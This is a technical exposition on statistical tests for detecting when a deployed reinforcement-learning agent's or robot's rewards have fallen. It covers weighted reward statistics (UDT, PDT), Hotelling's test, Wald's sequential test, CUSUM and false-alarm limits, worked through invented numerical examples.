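The 9% false alarm rate is an average over all the reference datasets the developers might have recorded, but they have only one. If its mean is one standard error too high, a test on 50 new episodes will give a false alarm 17% of the time. If it is one standard error too low, the rate is about 1%, but the test will miss more real degradations. Testing a fleet of robots against the same dataset does not average this error out, because every test uses the same reference mean.

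Replacing $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$ in the threshold with $\sigma\sqrt{1/K + 1/N}$ restores the 5% rate but reduces the test's power somewhat. The table lists how many new episodes the corrected test needs for 80% power.

| Fall in expected return | Very large reference dataset | 300 reference episodes | 100 reference episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 25 | 27 | 33 |
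| 0.1 standard deviations | 618 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

For the smallest fall, no amount of new data can make up for the uncertainty in the reference average. Developers can usually run a deployed agent for longer, but they cannot record more episodes from before the change. Before they stop recording reference episodes, they should therefore decide how small a fall they want to detect.

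In HalfCheetah, 300 reference episodes were enough to set the false alarm rate. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a rate of 5.3% for 10 new episodes and 300 reference episodes. Greenberg and Mannor also tried 100 reference episodes, which gave about the same power as 10,000 for the two changes they tested, a 30% higher penalty for force and a 10% reduction in gravity. These results come from a single task, and an environment with longer episodes or rare but very bad returns might need many more reference episodes.

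Greenberg and Mannor also need the table of variances and correlations for their own tests. When reference episodes are scarce, they suggest averaging the rewards over longer blocks or assuming that distant time-steps are uncorrelated, since both reduce the number of values to estimate.

### Simulated and real robots

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) makes the kind of comparison that Setup 1 describes. Five control systems each attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects, once on a cheap robot arm and once in a simulated copy of it, and the systems were not changed in between. Four were learned policies, and the fifth was a language-model agent that called one of these policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects. All five did worse on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

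The results for Galaxea 0.5 show why the size of the reference sample matters. It succeeded in 30 of 45 trials in simulation and 24 of 45 on the real arm. A 5% test that treats the simulated success rate of 67% as exact raises an alarm, because 24 or fewer successes would have a probability of about 0.04. Fisher's exact test also allows for chance in the simulated rate, which comes from only 45 trials. It gives a p-value of about 0.14 and raises no alarm. Another policy, GR00T N1.7, dropped further, from 25 successes to 11, and Fisher's test still raises an alarm, with a p-value of about 0.003.

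These calculations ignore that the arrangements were matched. Setup 1 does not require matching, but a simulator makes it easy. Matching removes the luck of getting an easy or hard arrangement. McNemar's test takes advantage of this by counting only the matched pairs of attempts whose outcomes differ. Across all five systems, 57 pairs succeeded only in simulation and 10 succeeded only on the real arm. If the environments were equally difficult, we would expect an even split. These pairs are not fully independent, because all the systems faced the same arrangements and one system used another, but this can hardly explain such an uneven split.

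How much matching helps depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports 60 matched trials for each of several policies. For one policy, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.70. The variance was 0.104 for the real scores and 0.054 for the differences between matched scores, so matching could roughly halve the number of real trials needed, provided that many extra simulations are run to estimate the simulated average precisely. In another experiment, the correlation was close to zero and the variance of the differences was about twice that of the real scores (0.029 against 0.014), so matching would have made the comparison less precise.

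None of these tests identifies why performance fell. In the tasks that involved putting objects in a bin, Hickok attributes much of the decline to the real bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in nine out of nine simulated attempts but only three out of nine real ones. A developer who saw only the success rates might have retrained the policy when a heavier bin could have solved much of the problem.

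A simulator's results are also a poor reference dataset for monitoring the real robot. Hickok's simulated success rates were too high, so a monitor that used them would raise alarms about a working arm. Simulated success rates can also be too low. In *DREAM* (2026), they were 7 to 14 points below the real ones in almost every case. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time and its simulator predicts 60%, its real success rate could fall by 10 points and still match the reference. Developers can avoid both errors by recording a new reference dataset on the real robot once they are satisfied with how it performs.

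## Weighting the rewards within an episode

The bootstrap test still needs a single number to summarise the new rewards. To improve on the plain mean, Greenberg and Mannor specify the kind of drop in rewards they want to detect, then use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the statistic that detects it best.

### The same fall at every step

A uniform degradation lowers the expected reward by the same amount at every time-step, from $\mu_t$ to $\mu_t - \epsilon$, and leaves the variances and correlations unchanged. A new fixed penalty per time-step would have this effect. When Greenberg and Mannor altered the gravity, mass and force penalty in HalfCheetah, some alterations lowered the rewards fairly evenly across the episode and others mostly in certain parts of it.

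The test for a uniform fall uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which has one row and one column for each time-step of an episode. Its diagonal holds the variances, and every other entry is the correlation between two steps multiplied by both their standard deviations. The statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards,

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t X_t, \qquad w = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The weight of a step is therefore the sum of its row in the inverse covariance matrix. The Uniform Degradation Test (UDT) declares a degradation when $s$ is below a threshold, which the bootstrap supplies. If the steps are independent, each weight is simply one divided by the variance of the step.

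In an invented example, an episode has two independent steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100 and an expected value of 10 each. The weights are 1 and 0.01. Over nine new episodes, the rewards average 9 at the first step and 12 at the second, so the average return is 21, above the expected 20. UDT calculates $9 + 0.01 \times 12 = 9.12$, which is 2.9 standard deviations below the expected 10.1 and has a p-value of about 0.002. The average of 12 at the second step is only weak evidence of improvement, because an average of nine such rewards has a standard deviation of 3.3.

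Every complete episode uses the same weights. If the last episode is incomplete, its weights come from the part of $\Sigma$ that covers the steps so far, so a step's weight can change as the episode continues.

### Why this sum is the best statistic for a uniform fall

Suppose the rewards have a multivariate normal distribution, which means that every weighted sum of them is normally distributed. Write $\mu$ for the expected rewards under $H_0$, and compare $H_0$ with a fall of one particular size $\epsilon$. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

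$$\ln\frac{f_0(x)}{f_A(x)} = \epsilon\,\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\,\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}.$$

The second term does not involve the data, and the first depends on the data only through the weighted sum $\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$. The ratio therefore increases with $s$, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false alarm rate has more power against this fall. The weights do not contain $\epsilon$, so the same test is best for a fall of any size.

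Greenberg and Mannor give a longer proof of this. They substitute the value of $\epsilon$ that best fits the data and show that the ratio still increases with $s$.

### How much the weights help

Real rewards are often far from normal, and UDT may then not be the best test. But episodes are independent, so by the central limit theorem both the plain mean and the weighted sum become approximately normal when the sample contains many episodes. Greenberg and Mannor use this to compare the two for $K$ episodes and a uniform fall of $\epsilon/\sqrt{K}$ per step. They shrink the fall as $K$ grows because both tests would otherwise approach 100% power and there would be nothing to compare. In the limit, the powers are

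$$\Phi\!\left(q_\alpha + \frac{\epsilon T}{\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{1}}}\right) \text{ for the mean}, \qquad \Phi\!\left(q_\alpha + \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right) \text{ for UDT},$$

where $q_\alpha$ is $-1.645$ for a 5% test. The quantity $\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{1}$ adds up all the entries of $\Sigma$ and equals the variance of the return. The ratio of the two terms that contain $\epsilon$ is the gain $G$, given by

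$$G^2 = \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{1})}{T^2}.$$

$G$ is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so for a uniform fall and a long enough sample, UDT is at least as powerful as the plain mean, whether or not the rewards are normal. But if the rewards are strongly non-normal, for instance because rare crashes cause enormous losses, some other statistic may be more powerful than both.

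For the two-step episode, $G^2 = 1.01 \times 101/4 \approx 25.5$, so $G$ is about 5. If the rewards are normal and each step loses 1 point, a 5% test on nine episodes has power of about 15% with the plain mean and 91% with UDT. By the formula for the individual test, the mean requires $G^2$ times as many episodes as UDT for the same power. For 80% power, that is about 156 episodes instead of 6.

Almost all of the gain in this example comes from ignoring the noisy step. A monitor that discarded the second reward and averaged only the first would also have a power of 91%. Adding the second reward with equal weight reduces the power. Greenberg and Mannor saw the same effect with the noisy later steps of HalfCheetah.

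They also express the gain through the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma$, which are the variances of $T$ uncorrelated combinations of the rewards:

$$G^2 = 1 + \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)^2.$$

In his blog post, Greenberg summarises this as the advantage roughly growing as the eigenvalues become more unequal. The paper describes every coefficient $c_{ij}$ as positive, but some can be zero, so unequal eigenvalues do not guarantee a gain. If all steps have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, the eigenvalues differ but the weights are equal and $G = 1$. The forty equally correlated values in the first section were such a case, so their plain mean was already the best statistic and only the threshold was wrong.

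### When a weight turns negative

Now let the two steps of the invented episode have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is $0.5 \times 1 \times 10 = 5$, and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 5\\ 5 & 100\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{75}\begin{pmatrix}100 & -5\\ -5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The row sums give weights of about 1.27 for the first step and $-0.05$ for the second, so a higher reward at the noisy step now lowers the statistic.

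Physicists know this effect well, because they use the same weights, scaled to add up to one, to combine correlated measurements of a single quantity. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (Valassi and Chierici, 2013) gives an example with two measurements, $99 \pm 4$ and $101 \pm 8$, whose correlation is 0.875. The best weights are 1.5 and $-0.5$, and the combined estimate is 98, below both measurements. The two tend to be wrong in the same direction, but the second is usually further off. If the second is higher than the first, both are probably too high, so the best estimate is lower than either. With two measurements, the noisier one gets a negative weight when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, a ratio that is only 0.1 for the two-step episode.

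When the first reward is one point above its mean by chance, the second is on average five points above its own mean. A high second reward therefore suggests that the first was also high by chance, and the negative weight on the second reward corrects for this. If the fall is uniform, this correction raises the power on nine episodes from 91% to 95%.

The correction makes detection worse if the fall affects only the noisy step. Suppose the second step loses 10 points and the first loses nothing. The statistic then rises by 0.53 per episode, away from the threshold, and UDT raises an alarm only 0.1% of the time, compared with 5% in an unchanged environment. The plain mean detects this fall 89% of the time.

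The opposite error is also possible. If the second reward rises by 10 points and the first stays the same, UDT declares a degradation 42% of the time. If the first reward also rises, by 0.2 points, the probability is still 19%. The same problem affects a test that Peter O'Brien proposed for clinical trials that measure several outcomes. One version, the GLS test, weights the outcomes by the row sums of their inverse correlation matrix. Montgomery and Mahnken (2020), in *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints*, warn that these weights can be negative, which can make a treatment appear beneficial when every outcome has got worse. For this reason, among others, statisticians usually recommend O'Brien's unweighted version.

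The optimality theorem covers only falls of the same size at every step, so these results are consistent with it. UDT can miss other falls even without negative weights. When the two steps are independent and both weights are positive, UDT detects a 10-point fall at the noisy step only 9% of the time, while the plain mean detects it 91% of the time. For the uniform fall, these rates are almost reversed.

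An operator who cannot rule out such falls could set negative weights to zero. In the correlated example, this leaves only the first step and reduces the power against the uniform fall from 95% to 91%. The statistic would no longer move in the wrong direction, but it would contain no information about the second step.

### Weights from a limited number of episodes

The theorems assume $\Sigma$ is known, but in practice it is estimated from the reference dataset. When Greenberg and Mannor estimated the HalfCheetah weights from only 100 episodes, the largest weights still correctly went to the first time-steps, but some later weights were noisy.

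Strong correlations make such errors more serious. Once a weight is negative, the calculated uncertainty depends strongly on the exact correlation, and a wrong value can make the result look more precise than it is (Lista 2016, *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*). An agent's developers can measure the correlations between its rewards and check how the weighted sum behaves on recorded episodes, whereas a physicist combining two published measurements often has to assume a correlation.

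This check is less reliable if the same episodes supply both the weights and the threshold. The weights then partly fit the noise in those episodes, so the statistic varies less on the reference data than it will on new data. For normally distributed rewards in 40 blocks and 300 reference episodes, a rough calculation gives a true standard deviation about 15% above the apparent one, which raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 8%. With 100 reference episodes, the rate is about 16%. Greenberg and Mannor found 300 episodes sufficient, but 8% would be hard to distinguish from 5% in their 100 runs per scenario.

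Developers can avoid the problem by estimating the weights from one part of the reference dataset and setting the threshold with another. Poor weights then reduce the power but do not cause extra false alarms. According to *Applications of the Wei-Lachin Multivariate One-Sided Test for Multiple Outcomes*, many researchers have found that O'Brien's tests also reject a true null hypothesis too often when their thresholds come from the standard $t$-distribution.

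### Falls in part of the episode

In Greenberg and Mannor's second model, partial degradation, the mean reward falls by $\epsilon$ at only a share $p$ of the time-steps in each episode, and the affected steps are unknown. The covariance matrix again stays the same.

The test for this model starts by transforming the rewards into

$$z = \Sigma^{-1}(X - \mu),$$

which has one entry for each time-step. Adding up all the entries gives the UDT statistic apart from a constant. If the monitor knew which steps had fallen, the best statistic for normal rewards would be the sum of the entries for those steps alone. As it does not know, the Partial Degradation Test (PDT) adds up the lowest entries, as many as the share $p$ allows. With 40 blocks per episode and $p = 0.9$, it keeps the lowest 36 and drops the highest four. When there are several episodes, it first adds the entries for the same time-step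 across episodes, so it drops the same steps from each.

Computing the exact likelihood ratio would require comparing every possible set of steps, and there are 91,390 ways to choose 36 blocks from 40. The exact ratio would also add a term proportional to $\epsilon$ to each set's sum. Greenberg and Mannor drop this term, which is negligible when the fall is small, and argue that any reasonable test will detect a large fall anyway. Without the term, sorting the entries is enough to find the lowest sum.

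They prove that for normal rewards the power of PDT is within $\mathcal{O}(\epsilon)$ of the maximum, so the shortfall is at most proportional to $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small. (The theorem is headed "uniform degradation" in the main text, but it concerns partial degradation.) This guarantee is weak, because a test that ignored the rewards and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would also satisfy it. When the fall is tiny, even the best possible test raises an alarm only slightly more often than it would with no fall, and that excess is itself proportional to $\epsilon$. The argument for PDT therefore has to rest on how it works and how it performs in experiments.

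PDT resembles conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes of an investment. Analysts often set its $p$ below 5% because they care about extreme losses. In PDT, $p$ is the share of the episode that has degraded. This share may well be large, so a small $p$ would discard useful data. Greenberg and Mannor use 0.9 and report that values from 0.9 up to just below 1 often gave the best results. They think this is because such values keep most of the information and still filter out a few misleading steps.

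Dropping the highest entries does not raise the false alarm rate, because the bootstrap also drops the highest entries of every artificial sample, which lowers the threshold to match.

An invented episode of ten independent steps, each with a variance of 1, shows when the filter is useful. UDT is then the same as the plain mean. Suppose nine steps lose 0.3 points each, the tenth is unchanged, and the tests use nine episodes. This is exactly the kind of fall that PDT assumes with $p = 0.9$, but both tests detect it about 82% of the time, so PDT gains nothing. Now suppose that the tenth step rises by 2.7 points, which cancels the losses. UDT raises an alarm 5% of the time, as if nothing had changed, while PDT drops the raised step and raises an alarm about 73% of the time. (Strictly, such a mixed change is not a degradation.)

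PDT does not solve the earlier problem of the fall at the noisy step. With $p = 0.9$ it rounds up to both steps, which makes it the same test as UDT. With $p = 0.5$ it keeps only the lower of the two transformed values. The quiet step's value varies ten times as much as the noisy step's, so a low value at the noisy step rarely affects the result, and PDT raises an alarm less than 0.1% of the time.

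In Greenberg and Mannor's pendulum task, the variance of the reward differs between steps by a factor of up to 100,000. Lengthening the pole lowered some rewards but slightly raised those with the largest weights. UDT cannot be expected to work in this case, and PDT could not overcome the extreme differences in weight either. Greenberg and Mannor's remedy was to run PDT in parallel with standard tests.

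*Efficiency of multivariate tests in trials in progressive supranuclear palsy*, by Yousefi, Gewily and colleagues (2024), similarly reports that a test's power depends on the shape of the change. They simulated trials of treatments for a rare brain disease whose severity doctors score on ten items. Testing the unweighted sum of the scores had moderate to high power when the treatment improved all items consistently, but testing the items separately had more power when it improved only a few. They concluded that no single method was best for every pattern.

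### Looking for a change in any direction

Harold Hotelling's test, which dates from 1931, makes no assumption about the direction or pattern of the change. If $\bar{X}$ is the average of $K$ complete episodes, step by step, the statistic is

$$H = K\,(\bar{X}-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\bar{X}-\mu).$$

$H$ is a squared distance between the new average and the old one, relative to the usual variation. A rise counts as much as a fall, and the test raises an alarm when $H$ is too large. Greenberg and Mannor adapted the test to incomplete episodes so they could compare it with their own tests.

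The table gives the probability of an alarm in the two-step episode with a correlation of 0.5, for 5% tests on nine episodes of normal rewards.

| Change in expected rewards | Plain mean | UDT | Hotelling's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps lose 1 point | 14% | 95% | 85% |
| Only the noisy step loses 10 points | 89% | 0.1% | 88% |
| Only the noisy step gains 10 points | almost 0% | 42% | 88% |

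Hotelling's test does well in all three rows because an episode of two steps can change in only a few ways. In longer episodes, the squared distance includes chance variation from every time-step, which makes a real fall harder to detect. For a uniform fall that UDT detects 91% of the time, Hotelling's test has a detection rate of about 78% with two steps per episode and about 25% with 40 blocks per episode.

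The last row of the table shows a second drawback of using Hotelling's test to monitor for degradation. An improvement sets off the alarm as readily as a loss. Yousefi and colleagues left the test out of their comparison for this reason, as they wanted to know whether patients had improved. An operator who uses it to monitor an agent has to check after every alarm whether the rewards fell.

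## The sequential test: quick alarms and rare false ones

When a change may come at any time, as with wear or weather, someone has to monitor the agent while it runs. In Greenberg and Mannor's Setup 2, a fixed agent with a reference dataset keeps running, and its rewards begin to fall at some unknown time. The monitor should raise the alarm as soon as possible after that. While the environment stays unchanged, the probability of a false alarm must not exceed $\alpha_0$ in a run of $\tilde h$ episodes. Greenberg and Mannor set this limit at 5% per 50 episodes for HalfCheetah and 5% per 30 episodes for two other simulated tasks.

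Their monitor repeats an individual test several times per episode, each time on the most recent episodes, and stops at the first alarm.

| | Individual test | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are these rewards lower than the reference rewards? | Have the agent's rewards begun to fall yet? |
| Data | One sample of $n$ rewards | A continuing stream, of which each check uses the latest part |
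| Error controlled | Probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm in one decision | Probability $\alpha_0$ of any false alarm in $\tilde h$ episodes |
| Measure of success | Power | Detection delay, and the share of degradations detected in a given time |
| After "no alarm" | The test is over | The agent keeps running and the next check follows |

### Many checks, many chances of a false alarm

Suppose each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in $k$ checks is then

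$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% for 10 checks and 92% for 50. Greenberg and Mannor's HalfCheetah monitor runs 40 checks per episode for 50 episodes, and does so for two different amounts of past data, which makes 4,000 checks.

These checks are far from independent. A check that covers the last five episodes shares nearly all its data with the next one, only 25 time-steps later, so the formula overstates the problem. The problem is still serious, because fifty episodes contain ten separate stretches of five, and 5% tests on these ten stretches alone would give an unchanged agent a 40% chance of a false alarm.

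The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted probability by the number of checks. With 4,000 checks, each is allowed a false alarm probability of 0.00125%. This keeps the total below 5% however the checks depend on one another, but Greenberg and Mannor consider it extremely conservative, because the total reaches 5% only if no two checks raise false alarms in the same run. Suppose a monitor averages the last 50 returns after every episode, so that consecutive averages share 49 returns. For a run of 50 episodes, Bonferroni puts the threshold 3.1 standard deviations of that average below normal. By a rough calculation, 2.4 would be enough, and the stricter threshold makes real falls harder to detect.

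Statisticians who run clinical trials have the same problem when they look at the results before a trial ends. They often allot little of the permitted false alarm probability to early looks and keep most of it for the final analysis, when they have the most data. A monitor has no final analysis, so Greenberg and Mannor use the same threshold at every check. They find this threshold by simulating whole runs of the monitor on resampled reference episodes.

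### Wald's test and the verdict a monitor cannot give

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, studied tests that check the data after every observation. His sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses as quickly as possible while limiting the probability of a wrong decision. For the delivery robot, the normal success rate is 80% and the degraded rate is 60%. After each episode, the test updates the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the results so far under the degraded rate divided by their probability under the normal rate. The ratio starts at 1, a success multiplies it by 0.75, and a failure multiplies it by 2.

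The test has two boundaries, which Wald's formulas put at 16 and 0.21 for a false alarm probability of about 5% and a power of about 80%. If the ratio reaches 16, as it would after four failures in a row, the test stops and declares a degradation. If it drops to 0.21, as it would after six successes in a row, the test stops and declares no change. While the ratio is between the boundaries, the robot keeps running episodes.

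The sequential test needs roughly 15 to 20 episodes on average under either hypothesis, whereas a fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs 30 or more. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

A monitor cannot use the second boundary. A robot that worked well for its first six deliveries may break down on its seventh, so the operator cannot accept "no change" and stop testing. As Greenberg and Mannor point out, a monitor either raises an alarm or continues, so it lacks the option of stopping at "no change", which limited the build-up of false alarms in Wald's test.

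Simply removing the lower boundary creates another problem, because the robot's good record can then delay the alarm by hundreds of episodes. While the robot works normally, the ratio keeps shrinking, and after 500 episodes it is typically around $10^{-20}$. If the success rate then drops to 60%, the ratio needs about 460 more episodes to climb to 16.

### CUSUM

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which prevents old good results from piling up in this way. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give it in the form

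$$W_{n+1} = \max\left(0,\; W_n + \log\frac{f_1(X_{n+1})}{f_0(X_{n+1})}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

where $f_0$ is the density of an observation before the change and $f_1$ the density after it. The test raises an alarm when $W$ reaches a threshold $b$. Before the change, the logarithm is negative on average, so $W$ stays near zero. After the change it is positive on average, and $W$ climbs. Each time $W$ drops to zero, the test in effect accepts that nothing has changed and immediately starts again.

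For an example, suppose an agent's returns are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and its operator wants to detect a fall of 10 points. The logarithm then simplifies to

$$\frac{100 - x}{10} - 0.5,$$

where $x$ is the latest return. A return below 95 raises the sum and a return above 95 lowers it. In the invented run below, the expected return falls to 90 from the fourth episode on, and the threshold is 5.

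| Episode | Return | Added | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 98 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 88 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 97 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 81 | +1.4 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 92 | +0.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 84 | +1.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 95 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 86 | +0.9 | 4.2 |
| 11 | 85 | +1.0 | 5.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the eighth episode of the fall. The last zero of $W$, in episode 3, also gives an estimate of when the fall began, because $W$ always equals the largest sum you can get by choosing a starting point and adding up everything since.

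The lowest return in this run is only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, so no single return is very unusual. Walter Shewhart's control chart, an older method, tests each observation on its own. Veeravalli and Banerjee write that it remains popular because it is simple, but that it can be slow to detect small changes. With a threshold of 5, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 930 episodes. A Shewhart chart with equally rare false alarms would need about 50 episodes on average to detect the 10-point fall, compared with about 10 for CUSUM. For a 30-point fall, both need two or three episodes.

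The operator must choose $f_1$, and therefore the size of the fall, before running CUSUM. The next table gives the average number of episodes to an alarm for two versions of the test, with thresholds that make their false alarms equally rare.

| Actual fall | CUSUM designed for 10 points | CUSUM designed for 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 | 12 |
| 5 points | 38 | 30 |
| 2.5 points | 140 | 92 |

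A wrong guess about the size of the fall matters little if the fall is larger than expected, but more if it is much smaller. If the average return falls by 2.5 points to 97.5, it is still above 95, the level below which the first version counts a return as evidence of a fall. That version's sum then reaches the threshold only through a chance run of low returns, which the fall makes more common.

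The standard test also assumes independent observations. If each return had a correlation of 0.2 with the next, perhaps because bad weather lasts for several episodes, bad returns would cluster and push up the sum. By a rough calculation, false alarms would then occur about every 200 episodes instead of every 930. Time-steps within an episode are often much more strongly correlated.

Mathematicians have extended CUSUM to dependent observations. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version by Tze Leung Lai that comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are very rare, but it requires knowing the distributions before and after the change. Greenberg and Mannor mention another version for signals in which each value depends on the one before it, but the cheetah's rewards follow a more complex pattern. They add that CUSUM is hard to adapt to more general patterns because its sum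 is not a linear function of the data. Using only whole-episode returns, as in the example, avoids the correlations within episodes, but the test must again wait for each episode to end.

### Measuring the delay

The power of an individual test against a given fall is a single number, while the average delay of a sequential test also depends on when the fall begins. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work on sequential statistics, states that among procedures with equally rare false alarms, none has the shortest expected delay for every possible starting time. For example, a monitor that is very sensitive around episode 200 and less sensitive at other times would detect a fall that begins at episode 200 faster than a monitor with constant sensitivity.

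In 1971 Lorden proposed judging a procedure by its longest expected delay over all times at which the change could start and all possible preceding observations. Moshe Pollak later proposed a less pessimistic measure, which also takes the worst starting time but averages over the preceding observations. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the two measures are equal for CUSUM. Its worst case is a fall that begins when $W$ is zero, as in the run above, because any higher value is closer to the alarm threshold. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), Lorden proved that CUSUM is close to optimal by his measure when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal at any permitted frequency of false alarms. These results apply to independent observations whose distributions before and after the change are known.

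The theory also gives the price of rarer false alarms. If $A$ is the average number of episodes until a false alarm, the shortest achievable delay for large $A$ is approximately

$$\frac{\log A}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average of $\log(f_1/f_0)$ per episode after the change. For normal returns that fall by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about $2.3/D$ episodes to the delay. That is 4.6 episodes for a fall of one standard deviation and 18 for a fall of half a standard deviation. An operator who mainly fears large falls can afford a strict limit on false alarms.

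Greenberg and Mannor stop each run after 30 or 50 episodes, so some runs end without an alarm. They report both the share of runs that ended in an alarm and the delay in those runs. The delay alone would be misleading, because a test that detects only one degradation in 20, but within two episodes, would look faster than a test that detects all 20 within five.

An average delay is also a poor measure for changes that end by themselves. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* argues that the usual criteria may not suit such cases. If fog lowers a car's rewards for 20 drives, an alarm on the twenty-fifth drive is useless, so the operator should choose the monitor most likely to raise an alarm within the 20 drives.

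### Three limits on false alarms

Setup 2 limits the probability of a false alarm in a run of fixed length. Much of the theory instead sets a minimum for the average run length, which is the expected time until a false alarm if nothing ever changes. A third option is to limit the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life. Veeravalli and Banerjee use "false alarm rate" to mean one divided by the average run length, while Greenberg and Mannor use it to mean the probability of a false alarm in a run of $\tilde h$ episodes.

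If false alarms are equally likely at any time and separate runs are independent, one can convert between these limits. With a 5% probability per 50 episodes, one run in 20 produces a false alarm, so the average run length is about $20 \times 50 = 1{,}000$ episodes. The probability of at least one false alarm in 1,000 episodes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

| Limit | False alarm within 50 episodes | Average run length | False alarm within 1,000 episodes |
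|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per 50 episodes | 5% | about 1,000 episodes | 64% |
| Average run length of 10,000 episodes | 0.5% | 10,000 episodes | about 10% |
| 5% over the whole lifetime | at most 5% | infinite | at most 5% |

The 64% is probably a slight overestimate for Greenberg and Mannor's monitor. The monitor's checks at the start of one run use data from the end of the previous run, so neighbouring runs tend to produce false alarms together.

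For a car that makes six drives a day, a false alarm rate of 5% per 50 drives means one false alarm about every five and a half months. Most owners could probably tolerate that, but a company with 100 such cars would get about five false alarms every eight days.

The number of false alarms matters less if there are many real ones. Suppose changes occur at random, on average once in 1,000 episodes. Under the 5% limit, false alarms are about as frequent as changes, so about half the time a false alarm will come before the change. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a Bayesian form of the problem that limits this probability directly. It requires a probability distribution for the time of the change. Operators can perhaps estimate this distribution for brake wear, but hardly for an unforeseen fault.

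The average run length doesn't require such a distribution and is still used, for example in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026). However, an average can hide early false alarms. If a monitor has a 50% chance of a false alarm in the first episode and otherwise raises one at episode 2,000, its average run length is about 1,000, even though half of its users get a false alarm immediately. Setup 2 rules out this monitor because it would violate a false-alarm limit of 5% per 50 episodes.

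Neither Setup 2 nor a minimum average run length prevents false alarms from accumulating. Under the 5% limit, a monitor of an unchanged agent is almost certain to raise one within 10,000 episodes. A lifetime limit prevents this. Wald's ratio without its lower boundary is one way to meet such a limit, because the probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 while the agent is unchanged is at most 5%. But this procedure earlier needed hundreds of episodes to detect a drop in performance after a long good record. Anytime-valid tests, which a later section covers, give lifetime guarantees and are designed to reduce this delay.

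### How far back to look

In CUSUM, the data in effect determine where the sum starts, whereas Greenberg and Mannor fix the amount of data beforehand. A check with a lookback horizon of $h$ uses the last $h$ complete episodes and the current episode so far. They ran tests with two horizons in parallel (5 and 50 episodes for HalfCheetah, 3 and 30 for the other tasks) and raised an alarm if either test triggered one.

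The agent with a mean return of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 illustrates why one horizon is not enough. After every episode, a monitor checks the averages of the agent's last 5 and last 50 returns, which have standard deviations of 4.5 and 1.4. It raises an alarm when either average is at least 3 of its own standard deviations below 100. By a rough calculation, this gives false alarms in about 5% of runs of 50 episodes.

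If the expected return suddenly falls by 20 points, the short average should cross its threshold after 4 episodes and the long average after 11, because the long average still contains dozens of returns from before the fall. If the expected return falls by only 5 points, the short average will settle just 1.1 standard deviations below normal, so it will seldom cross its threshold. The long average should cross its own after about 43 episodes. Greenberg and Mannor observed the same pattern in HalfCheetah, where the short horizon quickly detected a 30% increase in the penalty for force, but detecting a 10% increase required the long one.

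Running both horizons creates more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold has to be stricter and each horizon becomes less sensitive. In the example, the long horizon loses the most sensitivity. On its own, it could use the threshold of 2.4 standard deviations mentioned earlier and would detect the 5-point fall after about 34 episodes instead of 43. The short horizon would need a threshold close to 3 even by itself, because its averages share less data and so have more separate chances to raise a false alarm. The same trade-off applies when a monitor computes several statistics at each check, such as the plain mean and PDT.

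An operator who uses a fixed horizon must still decide what size of fall to look for. With the threshold at 3 standard deviations, a horizon of $h$ episodes reliably detects only falls larger than about $3/\sqrt{h}$ standard deviations of the return, which is 1.3 for 5 episodes and 0.4 for 50. Choosing horizons is therefore much like presetting the change size in CUSUM, but two horizons cover a wider range than one preset size.

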